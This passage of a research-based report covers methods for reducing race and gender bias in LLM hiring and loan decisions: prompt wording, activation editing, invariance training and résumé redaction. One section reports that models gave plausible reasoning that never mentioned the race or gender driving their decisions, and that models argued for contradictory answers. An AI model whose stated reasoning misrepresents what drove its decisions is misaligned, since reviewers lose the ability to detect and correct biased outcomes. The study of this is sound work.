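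A later study in effect varied the applicant's address, and its results were much less clear-cut. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used 8,373 counterfactual pairs built from real mortgage applications. Both versions in a pair had the same finances, but one had neighbourhood data from the actual, minority area and the other had data from a mostly white area with a similar relative income. The prompt never gave the applicant's race, but it did give the neighbourhood's percentage of minority residents. The team tested three instructions on four small open models.

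No wording reduced the gap in denial rates in all four models. With Llama 3.1 8B, telling the model to disregard the neighbourhood cut the gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but giving it the role of a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. With Qwen2.5-7B, the examiner role reduced the gap slightly, from 4.1 to 3.8 points, while an instruction to be fair and comply with the law raised it to 6.8.

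The instructions also changed the reasons for denial. Agarwal and colleagues made 60 comparisons, one for each combination of model, state and racial group. Without an instruction, minority-area applications received the vague reason "Other" significantly more often in 20 of them. With the instruction to comply with the law, that number rose to 35. A rejected applicant can dispute a debt ratio, but can do very little with "Other". (All the prompts used a chat format that three of the models had not been trained on, which may have weakened the instructions.)

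### Combined instructions and a diversity statement

Longer instructions may help, but the best evidence shows only a modest gain. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, adapted the 70 scenarios for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English and Dutch. Their best instruction told the model to act as an expert in unbiased decisions, to keep demographics from affecting its answers, and to identify the relevant facts before deciding from those alone. On average, it narrowed the gap between the most and least favoured groups by about 27%. Across all their instructions, the average reduction was 15% when the text stated the person's background and gender and 9% when a name implied them.

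That leaves far more residual bias than Tamkin and colleagues reported, but the measures differ. The gap between the highest and lowest of several groups shrinks slowly, because random variation alone puts some group at the top and another at the bottom.

Requiring models to give a reason for their hiring decisions did not reliably reduce the gender gap in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, which tested seven models from 2023 and early 2024 on 120 résumés. The requirement also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire a candidate, depending on the rest of the prompt.

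The same study tested a sentence telling the model to uphold the company's values of "diversity, equity, and inclusion" by evaluating everyone fairly and without bias. The models already tended to favour women for the job, and the sentence often seems to have strengthened that preference. In the tests with men's and women's names, the statistical evidence of a gender difference in hiring became stronger in five of six models. For GPT-3.5, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if gender had no effect) fell from 0.012 to about 3 × 10⁻²¹. The study's most extreme result, the threefold preference for hiring women, came from one of the prompts meant to reduce bias.

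The study defines bias as one minus the p-value, which depends on the sample size as well as the size of the gap, so it can't show how many candidates the sentence affected. The result is good evidence that the sentence didn't remove the bias, but weaker evidence about how much harm it did.

### Asking for neutrality or asking for a preference

The diversity sentence mixes two requests. "Evaluate everyone fairly and without bias" is a request for neutrality, meaning the same answer regardless of the applicant's group. "Uphold diversity" could mean that too, but a model may take it as a request to show preference by selecting more people from under-represented groups.

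A neutral instruction is meant to produce a discrimination score of zero. A preference is meant to produce a positive score for the chosen group, so if there was no disparity, a preference that works creates one. Even when a preference is meant to correct an existing penalty, nobody can tell in advance whether "give women the benefit of the doubt" will add one percentage point or ten. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) tested 29 models and found that they favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones, so a general preference for disadvantaged groups might narrow the disability gap and widen the other two.

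US employment law also treats the two requests differently. Title VII protects individuals of every race and sex, so an employer that prefers minority applicants can face a discrimination claim from a white applicant. The Supreme Court has allowed limited exceptions for narrowly designed voluntary affirmative action plans, in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). The plan in *Weber* addressed a severe under-representation of Black workers.

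Employers have since lost the official guidance on designing such plans. The EEOC issued it in 1979, separately from the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Employers following it had to analyse their own workforce, have a reasonable basis for acting and take reasonable action, and those who did so in good faith had a legal defence. The agency voted on June 29, 2026 to rescind the guidance, effective July 6, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*. The rescission is not retroactive, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), so the defence may still cover earlier decisions.

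Weber and Johnson remain binding because an agency can't overrule the Supreme Court, but their future is less certain. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reported in late August that the Justice Department was challenging the precedents behind voluntary plans. The Supreme Court has also made it easier for majority-group plaintiffs to sue by removing the stricter standard they used to face.

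A prompt that tells a model to prefer women or minority candidates falls far short of the plans the Court accepted. It would normally apply to every vacancy, without a workforce analysis or any limit on its effect, and it would leave a written record of the employer's intention. Employers should avoid such an instruction unless a lawyer has approved it as part of an actual plan. Neutral wording is much safer, and it should prohibit discrimination for or against any group. The instruction still needs testing, because neutral wording doesn't protect an employer whose model still treats applicants differently.

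### Comparing wordings on held-out cases

Picking the best of several wordings can greatly exaggerate the improvement if the final test reuses the cases used to pick it. Suppose the true gap is 4 points and an employer tests ten instructions, all useless, on 1,000 pairs with a flip rate of 12%. Each measured gap has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the errors were independent, the smallest of the ten gaps would average about 2.3 points, an apparent improvement of more than 40%. Testing every wording on the same pairs makes the errors similar, which reduces this false improvement but doesn't remove it.

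The final test therefore needs fresh cases, called the held-out set. The procedure is as follows.

1. Split the cases at random, with all versions of one case on the same side. The held-out set should usually be the larger, because measuring a 2-point fall in the gap can take 4,700 pairs.
2. Write a few candidates of different kinds and put them all in the same place in the prompt. Add two comparisons: no instruction, and a neutral sentence of similar length. The neutral sentence shows whether any extra text would have had the same effect. *AgentFairBench* (2026) includes a control of this type, which tells the model to use only the profile and apply the criteria uniformly. "Uniformly" already hints at fairness, so a blander sentence would be better here.
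3. Prepare a redacted version of each case, to show what the model decides when it doesn't have the markers.
4. Fix the selection rule before looking at any results. A reasonable one is to reject any wording that lowers accuracy or changes the overall acceptance rate by more than 2 points, then take the one with the smallest net gap, in either direction, for the worst-affected group.
5. Run everything on the selection cases with the live system's settings, and run some inputs twice to find the noise floor. If the test uses probabilities, several runs of each input may be necessary. Christian and Mazor averaged 50 calls per prompt for GPT-4.1 because its probabilities varied so much.
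6. Run the chosen wording and the two comparisons once on the held-out cases, and calculate a confidence interval for the change in the gap.

Suppose an employer with the same 4-point gap gets these results on the selection cases, with no loss of accuracy under any wording.

| Instruction | Net gap against women | Acceptance rate | Same decision as redacted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 points | 46% | 92% |
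| Neutral sentence | 3.8 points | 45% | 92% |
| Legal statement | 1.5 points | 47% | 93% |
| Imagined redaction | 0.4 points | 61% | 80% |

Imagined redaction has the smallest gap, but its acceptance rate is 15 percentage points higher and its decisions often differ from those on the redacted version. It therefore fails the rule, so the selected wording is the legal statement. If the gap with that wording is 2.2 points on the held-out cases, that is the figure to report.

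The employer should run the same comparison on every output it uses, including scores, salaries and reasons for rejection, since an instruction that fixes one may leave another unchanged. It should also repeat the test whenever the model version changes, because the wording that worked best on the old version may widen the gap on the new one.

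## Where fairness instructions fail, and editing the model instead

A fairness instruction that worked on held-out cases can stop working when the rest of the prompt changes. Employers often make such changes, for example by adding a description of the company or telling the model to be more selective. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) measured the effect of these additions, then tried to remove the bias by editing the model's internal state.

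### Adding a company's details to the prompt

The researchers took between 111 and 120 résumés for IT jobs and gave each one Black and White, male and female names with matching pronouns. Then they asked seven models whether to interview the candidate. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are commercial models. Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3 are open models, meaning anyone can download their weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

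Every prompt contained one of four fairness instructions. The first was a short reminder that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal. The second was Tamkin and colleagues' legal statement. The third told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, including job requirements that might needlessly exclude a protected group. The fourth was a three-paragraph text on equal opportunity that warned that favouring candidates by race in either direction only replaces one bias with another.

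The simple prompt contained little besides the instruction and the résumé. The realistic prompt named Meta as the employer, listed the job's locations and included a long passage about company culture from Meta's careers site. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model accepted Black candidates than White ones.

| Model | Simple prompt, average | With Meta's text, average | With Meta's text, range across the four instructions |
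|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 4.1 to 14.9 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 7.2 to 12.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 7.1 to 11.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 5.4 to 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 1.3 to 9.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 to 3.5 |

With the simple prompt, the average racial gap was below 2 points in every model. With Meta's text, it grew to as much as 12 points, always in favour of Black candidates. The models also favoured women with Meta's text, usually by less, and the largest average gap was 6.8 points in Mistral. GPT-4o already favoured women by 3.8 points with the simple prompt. When the prompt instead described General Motors and required candidates to be in roughly the top 10% of IT professionals, the four open models favoured Black candidates by 2.5 to 5.7 points on average.

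All the published figures come from runs with an instruction in place, so they show how much disparity remained but not how much the instructions had removed.

No wording was reliably best. Averaged over the seven models, the gap with Meta's text was 6.4 points under Tamkin and colleagues' statement and 8.4 points under the long text, even though the long text warns about favouring either group. With the short legal reminder, the gap was 1.3 points for GPT-4o and 14.4 points for Mistral. The ranking of the wordings is uncertain because each single figure comes from only 220 to 240 pairs, enough to detect a gap of about 6 points at a flip rate of 12%. The overall increase is much better supported, since it appeared in all seven models. *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* points out that an instruction to be fair relies on the model's implicit understanding of bias,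 which is not guaranteed to stay the same from one prompt to the next.

Part of the increase reflects a ceiling effect in the simple test, because Mistral accepted 87% of candidates there and only 40% with Meta's text. But its gap still grows from 0.17 to 0.49 in log-odds, so the longer prompt seems to have both made the model stricter and strengthened its preference.

Meta's text included a section about diversity, which might have encouraged the models to favour minority candidates. Karvonen and Marks deleted the section and repeated the test on the three commercial models, and the gaps stayed about the same size. A few general phrases such as "Serve everyone" remained, but the explicit diversity language can't have been the main cause of the gaps. Texts from General Motors and the software company Palantir produced gaps in the same direction, although both also mention diverse views or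 backgrounds. The experiment does not show why the preference always ran in this direction.

Fairness instructions can make very small models more biased, or lead them to make the same decision for nearly every applicant. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) asked Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B to accept or reject invented university and job applicants whose names suggested one of four racial groups. They measured bias as the standard deviation of the four groups' decisions for the same qualifications, averaged over applicants, on a scale from 0 to 50. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its hiring score from 8.6 to 20.3. Telling it that demographic characteristics must not influence the decision lowered the score to 0, but only because Gemma then rejected everyone. The same instructions made Llama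 accept nearly everyone.

### Reasoning before the answer

In all these tests, the models answered only yes or no. Karvonen and Marks also tried asking for one or two sentences of reasoning before the answer. They report that this eliminated the racial gap with Meta's text, but that the gap returned when they also required candidates to be in the top 10%. They don't offer a cause, but their acceptance rates suggest a partial one. The table gives averages over the four instructions, with the gap in log-odds of acceptance in brackets.

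| Prompt with Meta's text | GPT-4o: accepted | GPT-4o: gap | Gemini: accepted | Gemini: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no only | 59% | 6.6 points (0.27) | 49% | 8.4 points (0.34) |
| Reasoning first | 80% | 3.8 points (0.24) | 87% | 0.1 points (0.01) |
| Reasoning first, top 10% only | 20% | 4.6 points (0.29) | 47% | 7.4 points (0.29) |

GPT-4o's preference, measured in log-odds, hardly changed across the three prompts. Reasoning made the model more lenient, so fewer candidates were borderline and the same preference changed fewer decisions. A gap of 3.8 points remained, so "eliminated" is too strong a word for this model.

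Gemini became more lenient too, but its gap fell further than leniency can explain. At an acceptance rate of 87%, its original preference would still have produced a gap of about 4 points. Reasoning apparently did suppress the preference, until the demand for exceptional candidates brought it back almost in full. One possible explanation is that a solid résumé clearly meets a modest standard, whereas "exceptional" leaves the model more room for judgement. (The Claude results can't settle the matter, because the yes-or-no runs used Claude Sonnet 4 and the reasoning runs used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet 4 had rejected almost everyone under the strict prompt.)

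An employer that interviews one applicant in ten therefore learns little from a test in which the model accepts eight in ten. The test needs to be as selective as the live system, whether or not the model reasons before deciding.

### Reading the reasoning to find bias

Karvonen and Marks used keyword searches and GPT-4o to check the written reasoning wherever the reasoning prompts had produced a statistically significant gap. Neither method found an explanation that mentioned race or gender, so a reviewer could not have caught the biased cases by looking for such mentions.

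They then ran a harder test on Claude Sonnet 4, a model trained to reason at length before answering. They relaxed the selection standard to 20 interviews for 200 applicants, which raised the acceptance rate to 39%. The model accepted Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often than White and male ones. Its decision on 63 résumés changed when the name and pronouns changed, and again it never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning. Ordinary variation between runs may explain some of those changes, but it can't explain the overall gap.

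One résumé, tested under two names, shows why the model's reasoning is hard to fault. It described an IT specialist with a military background, about 20 years of experience and an engineering degree. For "Tamika Williams", the model recommended an interview, citing transferable skills despite the government background and dated format. For "Todd Baker", it listed the same strengths and much the same weaknesses but rejected him on the grounds that he might not be in the top tier. Each explanation is reasonable by itself. The bias lies in how much weight the model gave to the same weaknesses, which a reviewer can't compare after seeing only one version.

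Models also justify contradictory answers when no demographic attribute is involved. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. Arcuschin and colleagues attribute this to the model already leaning towards one answer and producing an argument to fit it.

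The attribute that affects a decision does sometimes appear in the model's reasoning. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for attributes that change a model's decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions but do not appear in its reasoning. In the hiring task, the search excluded some significant gender and race effects because the attribute had appeared in the models' reasoning. A mention of race or gender is therefore worth investigating, but its absence is no evidence that the decision was neutral. Running the counterfactual pair is a far better check, and it doesn't depend on the model's stated reasoning.

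### A recruiter persona with fairness training

Another way to ask for fairness is to give the model the persona of someone trained to be fair. Keita and colleagues tested five models with two personas. The regular recruiter had 4 to 10 years of experience, often relied on intuition under time pressure and had no formal training in reducing bias. The senior expert had 10 to 25 years of experience, used standardised frameworks to assess salaries and had formal training in ethics or fairness. Under each persona, the models estimated a salary for the male and female versions of every résumé. The table shows how much higher the average estimate was for the male version when the model considered the entire profile.

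| Model | Regular recruiter | Senior expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | $1,130 | $829 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $899 | $756 |
| DeepSeek | $1,924 | $1,763 |
| Llama | $2,082 | $2,715 |
| Mistral | $2,088 | $2,301 |

Every model gave men higher estimates than women under both personas, by 1.0% to 2.8% of the average estimate for women. The gap was smaller with the senior expert persona in three models and larger in two, but only the change in GPT-3.5 was statistically significant.

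Keita and colleagues also repeated the requests with instructions to base the salary on the name alone, or on the name and pronouns, which brought the number of comparisons between the personas to 15. The senior expert significantly narrowed the gap in seven of them and widened it in two, both with Llama. Six of the seven improvements came with the name-focused instructions, which are a useful stress test but which no sensible employer would use. The personas differed in experience and method as well as fairness training, so none of these changes can be attributed to the training. The senior persona also never told the model to ignore gender. These results are therefore weak evidence against explicit fairness instructions, but good evidence against assuming that a fair-sounding job description will have the same effect.

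To separate the effect of names from the effect of gendered wording, the researchers took 300 résumés and paired each name, title and set of pronouns with both masculine and feminine descriptions. Under the regular recruiter persona, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of the four models tested. Under the senior expert persona, these had a significant effect only in Llama, where they raised the estimate by 2.0%. The masculine wording raised the estimate in every model under both personas, by 1.0% to 2.9%.

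The persona may therefore have weakened some models' response to names while leaving their response to wording unchanged. With 300 résumés, this could easily be due to chance. Some of the wording effect may also be legitimate, because "technical lead" can describe a different job from "people manager".

### Moving activations to the midpoint

Activation editing changes the numbers in which the model encodes an attribute, rather than instructing the model to disregard it. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of these numbers. If race has such a direction, an activation's position along it indicates how strongly the text suggests one group or the other.

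Karvonen and Marks found the direction by running the model on Tamkin and colleagues' decision scenarios with Black and White versions of the person. In each layer they averaged the activations for each group and calculated

u = (average for group A − average for group B) / standard deviation, rescaled to length 1

They divided each of the numbers by its own standard deviation, so that numbers which always vary a lot would not dominate the result. The neutral point is halfway between the two groups' average positions:

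b = ½ (average for group A · u + average for group B · u)

The dot stands for multiplying two lists item by item and adding up the results, which gives a position along u. While the model reads a new résumé, the edit replaces every activation v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose inputs about Black applicants have an average position of 6 along this direction and inputs about White applicants an average position of 2, so the neutral point b is 4. The edit moves an activation at 7 to 7 − (7 − 4) = 4 and one at 1 to 1 − (1 − 4) = 4, so the model can no longer use this direction to tell them apart. The activation's components in other directions stay the same. The researchers made a second edit for gender in the same way and applied both at every token and in every layer, without changing the model's weights.

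A simpler edit would set the position to 0. In the example, 0 lies outside the range the model normally encounters, so this edit can disrupt everything that later layers calculate. In preliminary tests, zeroing the directions worked on Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Moving the position to the midpoint worked on all four models.

### How much bias remained, and at what cost

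The next table shows results from the same test with Meta's text on the four open models. The fairness instructions stayed in the prompt, and the results are averaged over all four. A positive gap favours Black candidates. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Race gap before → after (points) | Acceptance before → after | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
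| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 39.7% → 32.9% | −0.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 53.5% → 67.0% | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 83.1% → 86.7% | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 79.6% → 79.3% | −0.5 |

These results are much better than any instruction achieved in the same setting. Karvonen and Marks report that residual bias across all their tests was typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. Those limits apply to averages over the four instructions, where gaps in opposite directions partly cancel. An employer would use only one instruction, and residual bias then reached 4.5 points for race and 5.4 for gender, both in Gemma-3 12B. Some of that is probably noise, because there were so few pairs.

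The edit also reduced bias from a marker that had not been used to find the direction. The researchers replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. Howard University and Morehouse College, both historically Black institutions, signalled a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory signalled a White one. Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B and Mistral each favoured the Howard and Morehouse graduates by 7.6 points on average. After it, both models favoured the Georgetown and Emory graduates, by an average of about 2 points in Gemma-3 12B and 1 point in Mistral. A college can also signal prestige and region, but an edit derived from race alone removed most of the gap, which suggests that the models were reacting largely to race.

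The loss of general knowledge was small in three models and noticeable in Gemma-3 12B. Acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points with the simple prompt. Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes with Meta's text mainly to the correction of the bias. That explanation fits Mistral, whose acceptance rate for Black candidates fell to roughly the White rate, but not Gemma-3 12B, which accepted 48% of White and 59% of Black candidates before the edit and 67% of both after it. The edit made that model more lenient with both groups, for reasons unrelated to equal treatment. The résumés came with no record of who was qualified, so the experiment can't show whether the extra candidates deserved an interview.

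The main practical obstacle is that editing activations requires running the model on one's own hardware or having a provider do it. The researchers could not edit GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, so the results cover only open models with 12 to 27 billion weights. The results also cover only two racial groups and two genders. Age, disability and other attributes would each need their own examples and test.

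### Does an edit still work on another task?

Karvonen and Marks found their directions in short invented scenarios and used them successfully on long résumés. Nguyen and Tan had less success applying an edit in new settings. They searched Gemma 2B's activations for a 500-dimensional part that encodes race, rather than for a single direction. To test a part they had found, they copied it from one applicant's activation into a second applicant's. In up to 85% of cases, Gemma then made the decision it would have made if the second applicant had the first one's name.

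They then replaced that part of each activation with its average over applicants of all races. This cut Gemma's bias score from 13.5 to 5.8 in admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring, reductions of 57% and 38%. Deleting that part worked better in admissions but made Gemma reject every job applicant. In Llama, averaging reduced the bias by 32% in admissions but failed in hiring.

The edit found in admissions also lowered the bias score in hiring, from 7.3 to 2.7. But deleting a random part of the same size lowered it to 4.0, so knowing where the model encodes race explains only some of the reduction. The edit broke when the applicant's details appeared as a bulleted list instead of a sentence, with the edited model's acceptance rate dropping from 41% to about 4%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race outright, the bias score fell from 22.3 to 4.8, but averaging the entire activation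 did nearly as well, and acceptance rose by 20 points.

One edit may have generalised and the other not because Nguyen and Tan used much smaller models and edited only the last token in one layer, whereas Karvonen and Marks edited every token in every layer. No experiment has separated these factors. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2026) supports the more cautious view, concluding that demographic bias comes from mechanisms specific to each task. It reports that removing certain internal features in education tasks increased the overall bias. *DSO* (2025) also found that existing ways of steering activations do not reliably produce equal outcomes between groups. Its method learns the edit by trial and error, with a reward for the outcome the user wants, instead of assuming that the difference between two averages is the right thing to change.

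An edit along one direction can also leave traces of the attribute elsewhere in the activations. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested several edits on Llama-2-7B that pushed activations from one gender towards the other, then trained new classifiers to recover the original gender. The classifiers were correct 78.1% of the time on unedited activations and 93.8% after an edit that matched the groups' averages. A method designed to remove more complex traces lowered this to 63.3%, but it also made the person's profession harder to recover. Edits that move activations to a midpoint may behave differently, and information that a classifier can find may not affect a decision. Still, the result is a good reason to judge an edit by flips and gaps on the organisation's own cases, and to repeat the test whenever the prompt format changes.

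### Training the model to treat both versions alike

A more permanent option is to change the model's weights by training it to respond the same way to both versions of a case. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. Counterfactual invariance means that the substance and tone of an answer don't depend on a demographic attribute that is irrelevant to the request.

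They first trained the model on 10,000 prompts that mentioned no people, which left it largely neutral but not very helpful. They then used reinforcement learning, a standard method in which the model writes several answers, a second model (the reward model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This improved the answers but widened the demographic gap on Tamkin and colleagues' yes-or-no scenarios. For at least one small model, the finding supports part of Gao and colleagues' suspicion that later stages of training change a model's bias.

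The reward model was part of the cause. It scored identical answers about 0.24 higher when the prompt described a white or male person. That constant difference has no effect on training, because the method compares only answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also scored answers higher with the prompt they were written for, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. Training could therefore raise the score by tailoring answers to the person's group.

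Demir and colleagues tried four ways to counteract this:

- Response matching penalises the model for assigning different probabilities to the next word under the two prompts.
- Reward symmetrisation scores each answer under both prompts, after swapping words such as "she" and "he", and uses the average.
- Reward expectation matching pushes the average rewards under the two prompts towards each other.
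- The transformed version of that method makes the comparison under one prompt at a time, so that a general preference for one prompt cancels out.

For a pair of prompts about a woman and a man, the transformed version first calculates

gap under her prompt = average reward of the answers written for her − average reward of the answers written for him, reworded for her

It does the same under his prompt, and then adds a penalty to the training:

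penalty = ½ (gap under her prompt)² + ½ (gap under his prompt)²

The penalty is zero when answers written for either person would score equally well for the other.

All four methods slowed the growth of the bias, but none prevented it. With reward expectation matching, the gap on the yes-or-no scenarios ended far above its starting point. The transformed version received the best ratings for open-ended answers, which three other models scored for neutrality in substance, tone and assumptions about ability. Response matching did well on the yes-or-no scenarios but poorly on open-ended answers.

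Reward symmetrisation and the transformed method worked less well when training also included requests for which demographics matter, such as some medical questions. The gap on the yes-or-no scenarios ended at the same level as with ordinary training, although the open-ended answers were still more neutral. This mixture is the more realistic test, because any general-purpose model needs such requests in its training.

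Activation editing looks like the better choice for a yes-or-no screener, though nobody has compared it with invariance training on the same model and cases. It reduced large gaps to about one point, and an organisation can switch it off if it causes problems. Each run of invariance training took about 30 hours on three large GPUs, even with a model of only 4 billion weights. The training also covered only explicit words for race and gender, because its rules for rewording answers do not handle names. The training pairs came mostly from general advice and health questions, so training on hiring or lending decisions might work better.

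## Removing names and other demographic markers from the input

Redaction removes the applicant's name before the model reads the input, while fairness instructions, activation editing and retraining let the model read the name and try to limit its effect. The model cannot use a marker it never receives, so the protection doesn't depend on how the model interprets an instruction or on what else is in the prompt. But if the redaction software misses a marker, the model can use it as freely as before.

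If redaction removes every detail that differs between the two versions of a counterfactual pair, the versions become identical and the flip rate automatically falls to the noise floor. This low rate doesn't show whether markers still in the text affect the model's decisions. A pair test of a redacted system therefore has to vary the details that redaction leaves in, such as colleges or hobbies, as well as those it removes.

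### From a list of markers to a checked text

The work starts with a list of the markers that the documents contain. For résumés it might look like this.

| Type of marker | Examples | How to find it | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Name, photo, email address | Form fields, name-recognition software | Replace with a label or delete |
| Stated attributes | "Mrs", "she", date of birth, nationality | Word lists and patterns | Delete or neutralise |
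| Gendered job titles | Chairwoman, waitress | Word lists | Neutralise |
| Dates and places | Graduation year, home address | Patterns, lists of streets | Generalise |
| Affiliations and interests | Colleges, clubs, languages, hobbies | A second LLM or a person | Generalise or delete |

The organisation then decides which of these details it needs for the decision. A useful test is whether two people who differ only in one detail should receive different decisions under the organisation's own criteria. Age usually meets this test in medicine, because chest pain is much more likely to mean a heart attack at 70 than at 20, so hiding a patient's age during triage could be dangerous. The ability to speak Spanish meets it if the job involves Spanish-speaking customers. In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) removed racial markers from police reports but kept the victim's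 gender, because it can help a prosecutor judge whether a fight was mutual.

A relevant marker can often be reworded to reveal less. For example, "native Spanish speaker" suggests a person's ethnicity, so it could be replaced with "meets the Spanish requirement", which gives the employer only the information relevant to the job advert.

The simplest way to find the markers is to search for fixed patterns, such as an email address or the word "she". Named entity recognition goes further by using a trained model to label the people, places and organisations in a text. A second LLM, separate from the one that makes the decision, can also use context to tell whether "black" refers to a man's race or the colour of his jacket. The application form can help with any of these methods because it gives the software the applicant's name to search for everywhere else.

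The choice of replacement for a marker affects how readable the case remains. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used numbered labels such as "[Victim 1]" and "[Officer 1]", since a prosecutor can't follow an account of an assault if black bars cover every reference to the people involved. Neutralising a word means replacing it with one that doesn't reveal the group, such as "chair" for "chairwoman". Languages with grammatical gender need many more replacement rules. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) changed *Beraterin* (a female consultant) in German résumés to *Berater*, the standard form.

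Some markers don't sit in a field or a single word. As Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, point out, markers spread through descriptive prose have to be cut along with the prose. An organisation that cuts such a section should cut it from every résumé. When Chen and Xiao forced nine models to choose between a résumé with a section of additional information and the same résumé without it, the models picked the fuller one about 59% to 65% of the time, depending on its content. (Most of the models called nearly every pair a tie when they were allowed to.)

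Finally, someone checks the output for missed markers and for damage. Two figures summarise the result:

recall = markers removed / markers that should have been removed

precision = correct removals / all removals

Both require a person to mark up a sample by hand. A tester can check for misses with less work by redacting both versions of each counterfactual pair and comparing the outputs. Any difference between them is a marker that the redaction missed, though this finds only the kinds of marker that the tester varied. To check for damage, software can compare the redacted text with the original and flag any change outside the labels. This check matters most when an LLM does the redacting, because the LLM might reword a sentence or drop a fact.

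### A résumé at three levels of redaction

Suppose an insurer wants a claims team leader with at least five years' experience and working Spanish. An invented applicant sends this résumé.

> Mrs Guadalupe Ortega (she/her), born 14 March 1971  
> 48 Mission Road, San Antonio, Texas  
> BA in accounting, St Brigid's Women's College, 1993  
> Claims adjuster, 1993–2006. Claims team leader, 2006–2019 and 2021 to now.  
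> Guadalupe leads nine people. She cut the average time to settle a claim from 21 days to 12.  
> Languages: English, Spanish (native)  
> Treasurer, Latinas in Insurance. Coaches her daughter's softball team.

Removing the name, title and pronouns gives the following.

> [Applicant], born 14 March 1971  
> 48 Mission Road, San Antonio, Texas  
> BA in accounting, St Brigid's Women's College, 1993  
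> Claims adjuster, 1993–2006. Claims team leader, 2006–2019 and 2021 to now.  
> [Applicant] leads nine people. [Applicant] cut the average time to settle a claim from 21 days to 12.  
> Languages: English, Spanish (native)  
> Treasurer, Latinas in Insurance. Coaches [applicant's] daughter's softball team.

The employer loses nothing it needs, as long as a reference number links the text to the applicant. But this level of removal achieves very little here, because the résumé still gives her date of birth, and the college and the association both suggest that she is a woman.

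The next level removes or generalises dates and addresses.

> [Applicant], lives within commuting distance  
> BA in accounting, St Brigid's Women's College  
> Claims adjuster, at least 5 years. Claims team leader, at least 5 years, current job.  
> [Applicant] leads nine people. [Applicant] cut the average time to settle a claim from 21 days to 12.  
> Languages: English, Spanish (native)  
> Treasurer, Latinas in Insurance. Coaches [applicant's] daughter's softball team.

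The experience reads "at least 5 years" because exact figures would add up to more than thirty years of work, making her age much easier to work out. However, the model can't tell her from someone with five years in each job. Removing the break from 2019 to 2021 protects people who stopped work to care for a child, but it also hides a fact that some employers would consider relevant.

The last level covers languages, clubs and colleges.

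> [Applicant], lives within commuting distance  
> Bachelor's degree in accounting  
> Claims adjuster, at least 5 years. Claims team leader, at least 5 years, current job.  
> [Applicant] leads nine people. [Applicant] cut the average time to settle a claim from 21 days to 12.  
> Meets the Spanish requirement  
> Treasurer of a professional association

The best evidence for hiring her, the team of nine and the faster settlements, remains after every level of removal. The employer no longer knows which college she attended, that her Spanish is native, or that she coaches softball. Losing these details hurts her only slightly, but the same rules would hurt inexperienced applicants more. Coaching a team might be a school leaver's only evidence of leadership.

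*Small Changes, Big Impact* lists languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies among the details that typically stay in anonymised résumés. Some developers also keep institution names deliberately. In *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) audited a tool for sorting academic CVs that keeps them because they help to judge relevance. Masking the institution names changed a CV's score by only about 1 point out of 100 on average, and a committee still had to read half the pile to find 95% of the suitable candidates. However, the institutions were invented, so they had no reputation to hide.

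### How often redaction misses a marker

The CV sorter relies on rules and named entity recognition. On 300 invented CVs, it removed every email address and 88% of phone numbers, and it removed the surname completely from 96.6% of the CVs. The surname figure was 92.3% until the audit exposed a bug that stopped the software from recognising names with a middle initial, such as "Ada K. Lovelace".

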